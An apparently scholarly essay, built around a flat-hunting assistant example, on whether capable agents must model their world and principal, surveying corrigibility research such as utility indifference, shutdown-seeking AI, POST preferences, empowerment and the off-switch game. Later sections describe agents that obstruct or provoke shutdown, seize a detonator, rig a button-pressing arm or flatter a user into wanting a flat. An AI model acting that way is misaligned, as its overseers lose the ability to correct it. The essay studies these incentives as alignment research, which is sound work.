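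The method works because the assistant can always return to the state in which it sends an early enquiry. Its best chance of success then depends only on how often the agency answers, so the two options have the same odds as counts of heads from a biased coin. An imperfect assistant may switch too early or too late, but only where the two options are so close that the mistake barely lowers its chance of success.

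Making $N$ attempts requires a goal of depth $n = 2N + 1$. Repeating the procedure for every transition recovers the whole model, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

(The proof of this bound uses the almost identical estimate $k^*/N$.) For a transition with probability 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

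| Goal depth | Attempts | Largest error, regret 0.04 | Largest error, regret 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

As the last column shows, even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals.

For rare events, the limit on the error can exceed the probability itself. When a transition has probability 0.01, the limit at depth 51 and regret 0.04 is 0.02, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as three times as likely as it is. If a client abandons a search once in a hundred weeks, a fairly competent assistant need not have learned that this happens.

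Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about regret, but the procedure still worked. However, the agents planned with explicit models that the experimenters had built in. The experiment therefore supports the extraction method, but the claim that agents without built-in models must acquire them rests on the proof.

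### The exception for immediate goals

No such result holds for agents that pursue only immediate goals, meaning goals that depend only on the state reached after the first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability.

This is because a single step only requires ranking the available actions. If the assistant has to get an answer today and can phone or email, it only needs to know which is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. In the proof, every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

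Longer goals reveal more because the agent must compare sequences whose chances of success depend on the sizes of the probabilities. The exception applies to an assistant that takes one instruction at a time and can finish each in one step. Even perfect obedience doesn't show that such an assistant has a world model, let alone a model of the person instructing it.

### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

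Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to such agents. The first extension requires regret below one half, because an agent that settled every either-or question by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the model can still be recovered, but less precisely. For a probability of 0.5, a regret of 0.04 and 100 attempts, the error can reach about 0.076, compared with 0.051 for an agent that never randomises.

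Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each can be met by only two sequences, such as getting an answer to each of three enquiries or to none of the next ten. With such goals, the error for a non-random agent shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem.

The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, provided that the goals refer to the true states. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the attempts it needs, so competence means choosing the more likely option at the start. The agent may then achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and that the agent may not need a model of the hidden states if the goals refer only to what it observes.

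In the flat search, the woman's goals are the hidden state and her messages are the observations. The assistant's performance depends on the hidden state if success means that she has what she wants, but if success means that she says she is pleased, the assistant could do perfectly well without knowing what she wants.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the requirement on performance. The agent must do well on average over a set of tests, and may fail some of them badly. Each test is a bet on whether something will happen if the agent carries out a given series of actions. Let $m$ be the distance between the true probability and one half, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent takes the worse side. Its regret on that bet is

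$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

If the true probability is 0.9, an agent with a regret of 0.04 takes the worse side at most 4.5% of the time. If the true probability is 0.55, the same regret allows it to take the worse side up to 22% of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore get the clear cases right, but it can ignore close ones.

This leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose the woman's latest message is "Any new flats?" in two histories. In one she mentioned a job offer across town three weeks ago, and in the other she didn't. The chance that she will agree to a viewing across town is 0.9 in the first history and 0.1 in the second. If the assistant's memory is in the same state in both, it has to bet the same way in both, so its regret averages 0.44 over the pair. If such pairs are common in the tests, an assistant with low average regret must remember something that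 distinguishes the two histories.

Nayebi applies the same reasoning to *regimes*, hidden conditions that determine which bet is right. The woman might go through periods of saving money and periods of wanting to live near her mother, and send the same message in both. If the better bet depends on which period she is in, an agent can keep regret low only if its memory tracks the period. Such a memory is close to a predictive model of goal change. Unlike the internal model principle, Nayebi's argument does not require perfect tracking.

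### How narrow competence shrinks the model

Nayebi cites two other results from 2026 about agents with narrower competence. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, consider only *afforded* actions, those likely to have their intended effect in a given state. Picking up a block is afforded to a robot arm beside it, but not to one across the room. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent competent at long tasks made up of afforded actions must have an accurate model of those actions. The theorem doesn't cover other actions, so it doesn't require an assistant that can't phone landlords to know how they respond to calls.

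Ignoring some actions can even help a planner. Khetarpal and colleagues had a planner arrange three blocks using a language model's predictions. It found a rewarding state after 2.75 simulations on average when it considered only afforded actions, but never found one within its limit of four simulations when it considered every action.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much information about its environment an agent must contain if it has only one goal. The paper assumes that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely at the outset. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ policies that assign one action to each state. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the labels on the actions turns the environments where one policy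 is optimal into those where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

For an environment with 20 states and five actions, the size Richens and colleagues used, this comes to about 46 bits. Describing such an environment completely could take 1,900 independent probabilities. So an agent that perfectly maximises one reward must contain some information about its environment, but far less than a full model.

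### Tasks that depend on what the principal will want

In all the theorems about goal-conditioned agents, the agent is given a goal, and the theorem concerns what it does with that goal. Richens and colleagues count instruction following among the behaviours they cover, but their conclusion would be the same if the woman chose her instructions at random. An assistant that could carry out any of them well would need an accurate model of letting agencies and bus routes, but not of the woman.

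The theorems can apply to her if she is part of the environment and success depends on what she will want later. Suppose she goes on a two-week walk without a phone signal, and will decide while she is away whether to take the job across town. The assistant must reserve a flat before she returns, and it succeeds if she then wants that flat. Flat A is near her present office and flat B is across town. She will want B with probability 0.72, and A otherwise.

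To choose between A and B, the assistant needs to know very little about her, only that B is more likely to suit her. It would choose B whether the chance of that was 0.72 or 0.99. To choose well across a wider range of decisions, it needs to know the chance itself. Suppose a third flat, C, would suit her either way, but its landlord accepts only some applicants. If B has a 0.72 chance of suiting her, the assistant should reserve B when its chance of getting C is 0.65 and apply for C when that chance is 0.75.

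Nayebi's *threshold bets* have this form. Suppose an assistant faces ten versions of the choice, with the chance of getting C rising from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. A perfect assistant reserves B in the first seven and applies for C in the other three. Reserving B in seven of the ten gives an estimate of 0.7, and with this spacing a perfect assistant's estimate is never off by more than 0.05. An assistant that makes such choices well for many histories and many kinds of wish must contain a predictive model of how her goals change.

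The model would also be partly causal. Nayebi shows that if choosing an action counts as an intervention, the recovered transition probabilities describe what would follow from each action. For the woman, these could include how likely she is to want B if the assistant sends her three listings a day and how likely she is to want it if the assistant sends thirty. The internal model principle, by contrast, never requires a causal model.

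The assistant's model can still leave out the reasons for her choices. Richens and colleagues point out that when two features of the environment change in the same step, one may not be able to tell from the transition probabilities which caused the other. If the mother's illness and the wish for a spare room always appear in the same week, the assistant can plan perfectly without representing that one led to the other.

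Nayebi also proves that these probabilities don't determine what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Suppose half of all clients choose B after three listings a day, and half choose it after thirty. The extra listings may have made no difference to anybody, or they may have reversed every client's choice. An assistant with perfect predictions for both treatments couldn't tell which had happened, so it might not know whether it was manipulating anyone.

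Because of how the theorems define success, their standard of competence can also exclude an agent that refrains from influencing its principal, as a corrigible agent should. Before the woman leaves, the assistant could send her flattering photographs of flat B and raise the chance that she will want it from 0.72 to 0.9. An assistant that let her decide for herself would then succeed at most 72% of the time when 90% was possible, a regret of 0.2, and would fail a test that allowed a regret of only 0.04. One could avoid this by forbidding such actions, or by measuring success against what she would have wanted without interference. The second option depends on the kind of counterfactual that the transition probabilities don't determine.

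### A person who changes her mind for good

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can return to every state. This assumption fits a letting agency better than a person. The assistant can send a hundred early enquiries, but the woman may decide only once whether to take this job. If she takes it and never again wants to live near her old office, no later action can restore the state in which she was undecided.

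No agent could then achieve a goal that required 25 such decisions. Because the best achievable chance of success would be zero, every assistant would meet the standard, and its choices would provide no information. With one attempt, the goal has depth 3. Even if the theorem still applied, its error bound for a probability of 0.5 and a regret of 0.04 would be 0.51, which allows any estimate from 0 to 1.

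The assumption that transition probabilities never change is also a problem, because the woman may become quicker to change her mind as the search goes on. One could restore fixed probabilities by including her fatigue, her age and everything that has happened to her in the state. But the more history a state includes, the less likely it is to recur, which makes the first problem worse. Conant and Ashby allowed for slow change by letting the regulator's model change along with the system, but this does not cover a sudden decision to move back to her home town.

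The assumptions are more plausible for an assistant that serves thousands of people. Each client may face a job offer across town only once, but the assistant repeatedly meets clients in that position. To serve them all competently, it might have to model how people in that situation tend to change their minds. That would be a model of clients in general, and it would cover this woman only to the extent that her messages showed which sort of client she was.

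Nayebi's theorems for hidden states suit a single person better, because they concern bets made after a given history and don't require that history to recur. But they assume low average regret over many possible histories, and the woman will live through only one. Applying them to her requires defining how well the assistant would have done if her life had gone differently. Serving her well for six weeks is much weaker evidence that the assistant has a model than low average regret over many histories would be.

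Even then, as Nayebi puts it, no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". If the assistant could phone the woman on her walk before reserving anything, it wouldn't have to bet on her future wishes. It could search competently with a good model of the housing market and a record of what she last said.

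## The view that reading the current instruction is enough

The argument against needing a model is that the assistant can usually phone the woman and ask what she wants. She knows her own wishes better than any model of her would, so a record of her current goal should be enough.

Brooks (1990) made the same argument about a robot's physical surroundings in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. He objected to building robots around a detailed internal description of their surroundings, because a description goes out of date and leaves things out. The surroundings themselves are always current and complete, so for Brooks "the world is its own best model", provided the robot senses it "appropriately and often enough".

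Two of Brooks's robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that could detect only whether something was near. One layer of the program kept the car from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third drove it towards anything that moved. Together, the layers made the car follow a moving object at a short distance. The program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, and nothing in it represented where the object was going or why.

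The agent on the ring of twelve squares needed the target's own rule because it had to stay on exactly the same square. Tom and Jerry didn't need such a rule because they followed at a short distance and sensed their surroundings very often. An assistant could follow a person's goals in the same way, with a small lag. But a robot can measure a wall hundreds of times a second without disturbing it, whereas a person has to stop what she is doing to answer a question.

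### How often is often enough

Suppose the woman always states her goal accurately, and each day has a 0.05 chance of replacing it with a new one and never going back. She would then change her goal about twice in six weeks, as in the flat search. An assistant that reads her message each evening and acts on it the next day works towards the wrong goal on the days she changes it, which are about 5% of days, or two in the whole search. Few people would want it to study her character to avoid those two days of misdirected work.

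Some jobs can't be revised once they have begun. If a tenancy application takes ten days and the fee is not refundable, her goal has to survive all ten. The chance of that is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so about 40% of such applications end out of date. (If she only ever switched between two goals, she would sometimes have switched back by the end, and the figure would be 33%.)

| Days before the assistant can revise the job | Chance that it ends out of date |
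|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Asking her every hour during the ten days wouldn't help, because the assistant couldn't act on the answers. Reading the instruction works best for short jobs, which are also the jobs where even perfect performance doesn't imply that the agent has a world model.

Whether prediction would help with the long jobs depends on how her changes are distributed. In this example they are *memoryless*, meaning that the chance that she changes her mind tomorrow is 0.05 whether she last did so yesterday or a month ago. If her next goal is also equally likely to be any of a great many, then even somebody who had studied her for years could do no better than to guess that in ten days she will want what she wants today.

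Only the rate of her changes is left to learn, and it is still worth knowing. Suppose the ten-day application is worth 10 if she still wants the flat at the end, and a five-day application for a plainer flat is worth 7. The longer application has the higher expected value at a rate of 0.05 a day (6.0 against 5.4), but the shorter one does at 0.10 (4.1 against 3.5). An assistant that knows the rate can therefore make better commitments, although the rate alone is a very limited model of a person.

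Suppose instead that she changes her goal exactly every twenty days, which gives the same average rate. A ten-day job begun on a random day will be out of date by the end half the time, so an assistant that only reads her messages does worse than before. An assistant that also counts the days since her last change can start every ten-day job within ten days of a change and finish before the next one. That count is a small predictive model of goal change, and the assistant does better with it than by reading alone. So the argument from Brooks holds for a given principal if her changes have no pattern the agent could learn, or if the agent never makes long commitments.

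### Following instructions with imperfect motives

Another argument for relying on instructions is safety. An AI that acted on its own idea of what people want would need that idea to be very accurate, because hard optimisation magnifies small errors. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts this for a "sovereign" AI, one that people would trust to shape the future and that would not accept correction. If it pursued slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard, the result could be almost worthless to us.

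Carlsmith thinks there is more room for error with an AI that follows instructions safely. The most important motives are then those that make it reject *rogue* options, such as deceiving people or escaping its developers' control. These motives apply to actions, so the AI needn't care about the same distant outcomes as we do, and the motives needn't resemble human ones. Carlsmith compares the AI to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no person would make.

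In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues that this approach works only if the AI follows instructions when it can't go rogue, without merely pretending to be aligned. It must also keep following them when it could do catastrophic damage, and the instructions must rule out such damage. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about that last condition, since sabotage and seizing power violate almost any reasonable instruction. The hard part is getting the AI to keep following instructions in dangerous situations, because developers can't safely test this and may not get a second try.

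Carlsmith also grants that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover. To Carlsmith, relying on strange motives in AIs smarter than people seems "extremely dangerous", and something to move beyond quickly.

This argument is about motives, and it supports only part of the answer "no". It implies that the assistant doesn't have to share the woman's wish to live near her mother, or hold a perfect theory of it, but it leaves open whether the assistant contains a model of her. Carlsmith thinks that training on human writing probably gives AI systems many human-like concepts, including helpfulness and honesty.

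An agent that reads instructions also needs a rule for deciding which one is current. Suppose the woman says on Monday that she will never pay more than £1,200, and on Friday asks to see flats at £1,300. An assistant that obeys the latest message will show her the flats, and one that keeps to earlier limits won't. If the second assistant always ranks earlier instructions above later ones, she can't change that by telling it to stop. Designers therefore have to build agents that accept a change of goal, and several have tried to do this with almost no model of the person.

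### Indifference to a switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI with uncertain motives and a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection. A sufficiently capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong's remedy is to make the AI indifferent to being blown up.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) works this out for a shutdown button. The agent takes a first action $a_1$, makes an observation $o$ that reveals whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. The programmers supply a normal goal, $U_N$, and a goal that rewards shutting down, $U_S$. The obvious design gives the agent $U_S$ if they press the button and $U_N$ if they don't.

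That design fails because the agent can influence which goal it gets. Suppose it can leave the button alone, spend some effort making a press less likely, or spend the same effort provoking one:

| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected value if shutdown is worth 0 | Expected value if shutdown is worth 20 | Expected value with indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
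| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Obstruct the button | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

When shutdown is worth too little, the agent obstructs the button, and when it is worth too much, the agent provokes a press. A carefully chosen fixed value could prevent both, but only until the agent's prospects changed. An agent that had just won the lottery, for instance, would have more to lose from shutdown. Utility indifference therefore recalculates the value for each first action:

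$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The correction $f$ gives a press the same expected value as no press, whatever the agent does first. The agent therefore ranks its first actions by $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$ alone, as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. If somebody does press it, the agent's second action can't change $f$, so the agent does what $U_S$ rewards, which is to shut down.

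Such an agent must represent which observations count as a press, and what its actions lead to when there is no press. The overall chance of a press cancels out, so the agent doesn't need to forecast it or know the programmers' reasons. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the problem for any switch between two goals, so the method could cover the woman's change from low rent to a short commute, though somebody would have to specify both goals in advance.

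Soares and colleagues find two faults in their own design, both because the agent won't give up anything to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't spend even a moment making the machines stop when somebody presses the shutdown button. It also won't repair the button if it breaks. Armstrong's version avoids the problem with the machines, but it makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

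The other fault makes the people relevant again, because the agent can gain by influencing when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then the coin has landed heads in every case without a press, and the agent's expected value rises to 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

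People can have the same effect as the arm. If the agent notices that its programmers tend to press the button after what it regards as good news, it has a reason to change that tendency. The overall chance of a press still cancels out, but the connection between presses and other events does not, and that connection depends on the programmers' habits. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve this problem. They consider the problem with the machines harder because it comes from the compensation central to the method.

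*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI escaped control, it would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had objected that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. Goldstein considers this problem less serious, and notes that an AI with access to its own off-button will simply push it.

### No preference about when to stop

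The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences instead of compensating it. Thornley's 2024 theorem shows why ordinary preferences cause trouble. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out the theorem's six assumptions, including that the agent has transitive preferences, plans backwards from the end, and cares about the results of tampering with its shutdown button but not about the tampering itself. An agent that meets all six assumptions acts on its overall preference between the outcomes it can bring about. Many such agents would expect to do more good by staying on, so they would try to prevent shutdown.

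An agent with no preference between stopping early and stopping late has nothing of this kind to act on. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A flat-hunting assistant with these preferences would prefer a good ten-week search to a bad one, but have no preference between a ten-week search and a four-week one.

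Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will prefer whichever one adds a pound a year, but someone torn between law and music usually stays torn when the law firm adds a pound. Similarly, making a ten-week search slightly better gives the POST assistant no reason to prefer it to a four-week one, so its designers don't have to keep two values exactly equal.

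Thornley proves that an agent satisfying POST and some further conditions maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose that leaving the off switch alone is worth 4 if the search lasts four weeks and 10 if it lasts ten. Tampering takes effort, which reduces these values to 3 and 9, but it raises the chance of a ten-week search from 0.5 to 0.9. An ordinary agent tampers because doing so raises its expected utility from 7 to 8.4. The POST agent leaves the switch alone because tampering is worse at both lengths.

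This agent has to represent what its actions achieve in a run of each length. It doesn't need to know who might stop it or why, and a forecast of shutdown would not change its choice in this case. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents to move around grids, and reduced an agent's reward as it repeated a run length. The agents learned to vary the length at random and to pursue their goals effectively within each one. This shows that the preferences can be trained in a very small world.

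A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent with no preference between a ten-week search and a four-week one might swap the first for the second, then swap the second for a slightly worse ten-week search. The usual reply is that the agent can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. To do that, it must remember its past choices, but it still doesn't need to know anything about its principal.

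A limit that matters more here is that POST concerns when the agent stops, while the woman mostly wants to change what it is doing. She might make up her own mind during a six-week search, or the assistant might spend the same six weeks talking her into wanting flats that are easy to find. Because both searches are the same length, POST allows the assistant to prefer the second.

### Widening a person's options

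Another family of designs doesn't ask for a goal at all. If the assistant collects the woman's references and proof of income, she can apply for almost any flat the day she sees it, whatever she turns out to want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, make this idea precise with *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect her future:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

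Here $A$ is a series of actions starting from state $s$, $S_T$ is the final state, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. When the effects of actions are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person could reach.

Du and colleagues tested this with a simulated person whom heavy blocks had trapped in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person was trying to reach. It either inferred the goal from the person's moves or tried to increase empowerment:

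| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all the squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant guessed wrong and pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so both stayed stuck. The empowering assistant was slower but avoided this. Inference was still the better method when the list of candidate goals was short and correct.

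In a second experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot program. They succeeded 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a small reward based on a rough measure of empowerment. When that reward was too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented it from landing, because a craft on the ground can reach few other positions.

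These assistants still used some information about people. The grid assistant assumed the person could step onto any free neighbouring square. The copilot remembered the user's last 20 inputs, and its training rewarded landing at the right site, even though the copilot couldn't see where that site was. So the grid experiment is cleaner evidence that an assistant can help without inferring goals, but its person was simulated by a simple program.

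*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to larger problems. The assistant learns to predict future states both with and without the person's current action as an input. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the person has, and the higher the assistant's reward. The assistant needs to observe the person's actions and learn what follows from them, but it never estimates what she is trying to achieve.

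They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with simulated partners that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred the partner's reward and 5 for the earlier empowerment method. An assistant that acted at random scored 69, higher than both of those methods. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their assistant's gain over random actions was small, 8.4 against 6.0.

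Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, more of this influence raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward. The proof needs a stronger model of people than the method does. It assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family whose decision to have a child leaves them fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant designed to keep options open might work against that decision, just as it might keep the woman from ever signing a lease.

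Widening one person's options can also narrow someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that an assistant serving one user reduced a bystander's control in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grids, depending heavily on the assistant's objective and abilities.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the approach to language models that help people write code. They reason that a programmer has little influence while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write that part and stop where a decision begins. To find that point, they use a language model to estimate how likely each continuation of an existing program is, then train the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The threshold was 1 in 16 for the assistant that people tried.

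Eighteen programmers compared the empowering assistant with one limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion, and 14 (78%) preferred the empowering one. It made fewer suggestions than the limited assistant, about 208 per person compared with 333, and the programmers accepted a larger share of them, 8.1% compared with 6.2%. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, where much of the code is routine.

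The language model that picks the stopping points isn't given the problem the programmer is solving, so it has no description of the goal. But it must predict what the programmer will type next. The assistant relies on this prediction of what the person will do instead of inferring what they want.

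## The view that serving a person requires inferring what lies behind the instruction

Suppose the woman looks at a flat for £1,200 a month and writes, "Find me something cheaper." She may be unable to afford £1,200, or she may think this flat isn't worth the price but be willing to pay it for a better one. An assistant could understand her message and still not know what to search for. On this view, her message is evidence about what she wants, and the assistant needs some model of how her wants produce her words.

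Bayes' rule shows where that model enters:

$$P(\text{want} \mid \text{words}) \propto P(\text{words} \mid \text{want})\,P(\text{want})$$

Suppose both explanations are equally likely before she writes. If people who can't afford a flat send this message 80% of the time, and people who merely find it overpriced send it 20% of the time, the chance that she can't afford it is 0.8. But if she is embarrassed about money, she might send this message only 10% of the time when she can't afford the flat, and otherwise complain about the kitchen. The chance then falls to one third, and the assistant should run a different search in response to the same words. The two cases differ only in $P(\text{words} \mid \text{want})$, which is a model of the woman, however crude.

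### From meaning to values

Doing what she means could take far more knowledge than this. When she says "Find me a cheap flat", she leaves unsaid that the flat shouldn't be above a nightclub, that the assistant shouldn't lie to the landlord about her salary, and that it should stop if she tells it to. These conditions all come from what she cares about. To fill them in correctly for every instruction she could give, an agent would have to know everything she cares about that an instruction could affect. On this argument, following instructions perfectly amounts to knowing the principal's values, so building an agent that follows instructions doesn't avoid the problem of teaching it values.

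Even if that is right, two agents with the same knowledge of her values can behave differently. If both know that she would love a balcony, one might book viewings of flats with balconies because she would enjoy having one, while the other waits because she hasn't asked. There may also be no single correct account of her values. Someone who keeps failing to give up smoking may want to stop and sometimes slip, or may want to smoke and feel obliged to try to stop. An agent needs some rule for choosing between these readings, and observing the smoker for longer may not provide one.

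A more practical reply is that the assistant can ask the woman what she meant. Suppose that a week of searching for the wrong thing is 100 times as bad for her as answering a question. If the assistant is 80% sure what she meant, guessing is on average 20 times as bad for her as a question, so it should ask. Asking remains worthwhile until it is 99% sure. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possible wishes.

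To choose those questions, though, the assistant needs a list of her possible wishes and some idea of which are likely. If it has never considered that she might object to a lie about her salary, it won't ask. Clarifying questions can therefore replace much of what the assistant would otherwise need to know about this woman, but it still needs to know what people in her position might want and which mistakes would matter to them.

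### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) express this view mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They define a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The state of the world is $s$, the human's and robot's actions are $a^H$ and $a^R$, and $\theta$ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises them as it watches her.

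Because the players share a reward, both benefit if the human teaches and the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the state of the world and its current belief about $\theta$, so it needs no other record of what the human has done.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want by assuming that they act efficiently, as if no robot were watching. One of the paper's examples shows why they might not. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.51$, she would work most efficiently by making two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would learn only that $\theta$ is above one half. If it considered all such values equally likely,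 it would estimate 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

People therefore have a reason to choose actions for the information they give the robot, and a robot that doesn't allow for this can become impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and each of them adds one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top.

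Suppose she wants the first shape, the robot gives that a probability of 0.2, and she puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would be equally happy to start at the side or on top. Its belief in the first shape therefore rises only to one third, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had started on top, it would have put its block at the side and completed the same wrong shape. She can't prevent this with any move if the robot's initial belief in her goal is below one third.

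Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix the problem by having the robot model her as someone who anticipates its response. A person who wanted the second shape would start on top, because the robot would then reliably finish it, so starting at the side means that she wants the first shape. If she is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of this whatever it believed before. Their guarantee covers games in which every goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty. In those games, she regains control that she had lost when the robot used a cruder model of her.

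In the original definition, $\theta$ never changes, so it can't represent the woman's current goal for the flat search. It could represent something more stable, such as how she would weigh rent against commuting time in any job. Her new job would then be a change in $s$, and the agent could work out her new goal from $s$ and $\theta$. Such an agent has part of a causal model of the principal, since it represents why the job changes what she wants. But if her underlying values also change, a fixed $\theta$ is not enough.

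### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same approach to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the assistant is considering paying a deposit on a flat. It thinks this is worth +10 to the woman with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $p$, deferring to her is worth

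$$0.6(1-p)\times 10 - 0.4\,p \times 10 = 6 - 10p$$

If she never errs, deferring is worth 6, because she allows the good deposits and stops the bad ones. Deferring beats acting only if $p$, the probability that she errs, is below 0.4. Whether the assistant defers therefore depends on its estimate of how often she makes mistakes.

More generally, if the assistant thinks the action is good with probability $q$, acting is worth $20q - 10$ and deferring is worth $10(q - p)$. It prefers deferring only when $p < 1 - q$, that is, when it expects her to be wrong less often than it would be if it acted.

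| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

An assistant that learns more about the person it serves will therefore defer to her less, unless it also comes to trust her judgement more. She benefits if its confidence is justified, but if it has become overconfident, she loses the ability to correct it when she most needs to.

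Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad. They also show that, to have a reason to defer, the robot must model the person's choice as depending on what is good for her. If she allowed 70% of deposits at random, waiting would be worth only 1.4, less than paying at once, so the assistant would not wait. Utility indifference, by contrast, cancels out the chance of a button press, whatever the reason for it.

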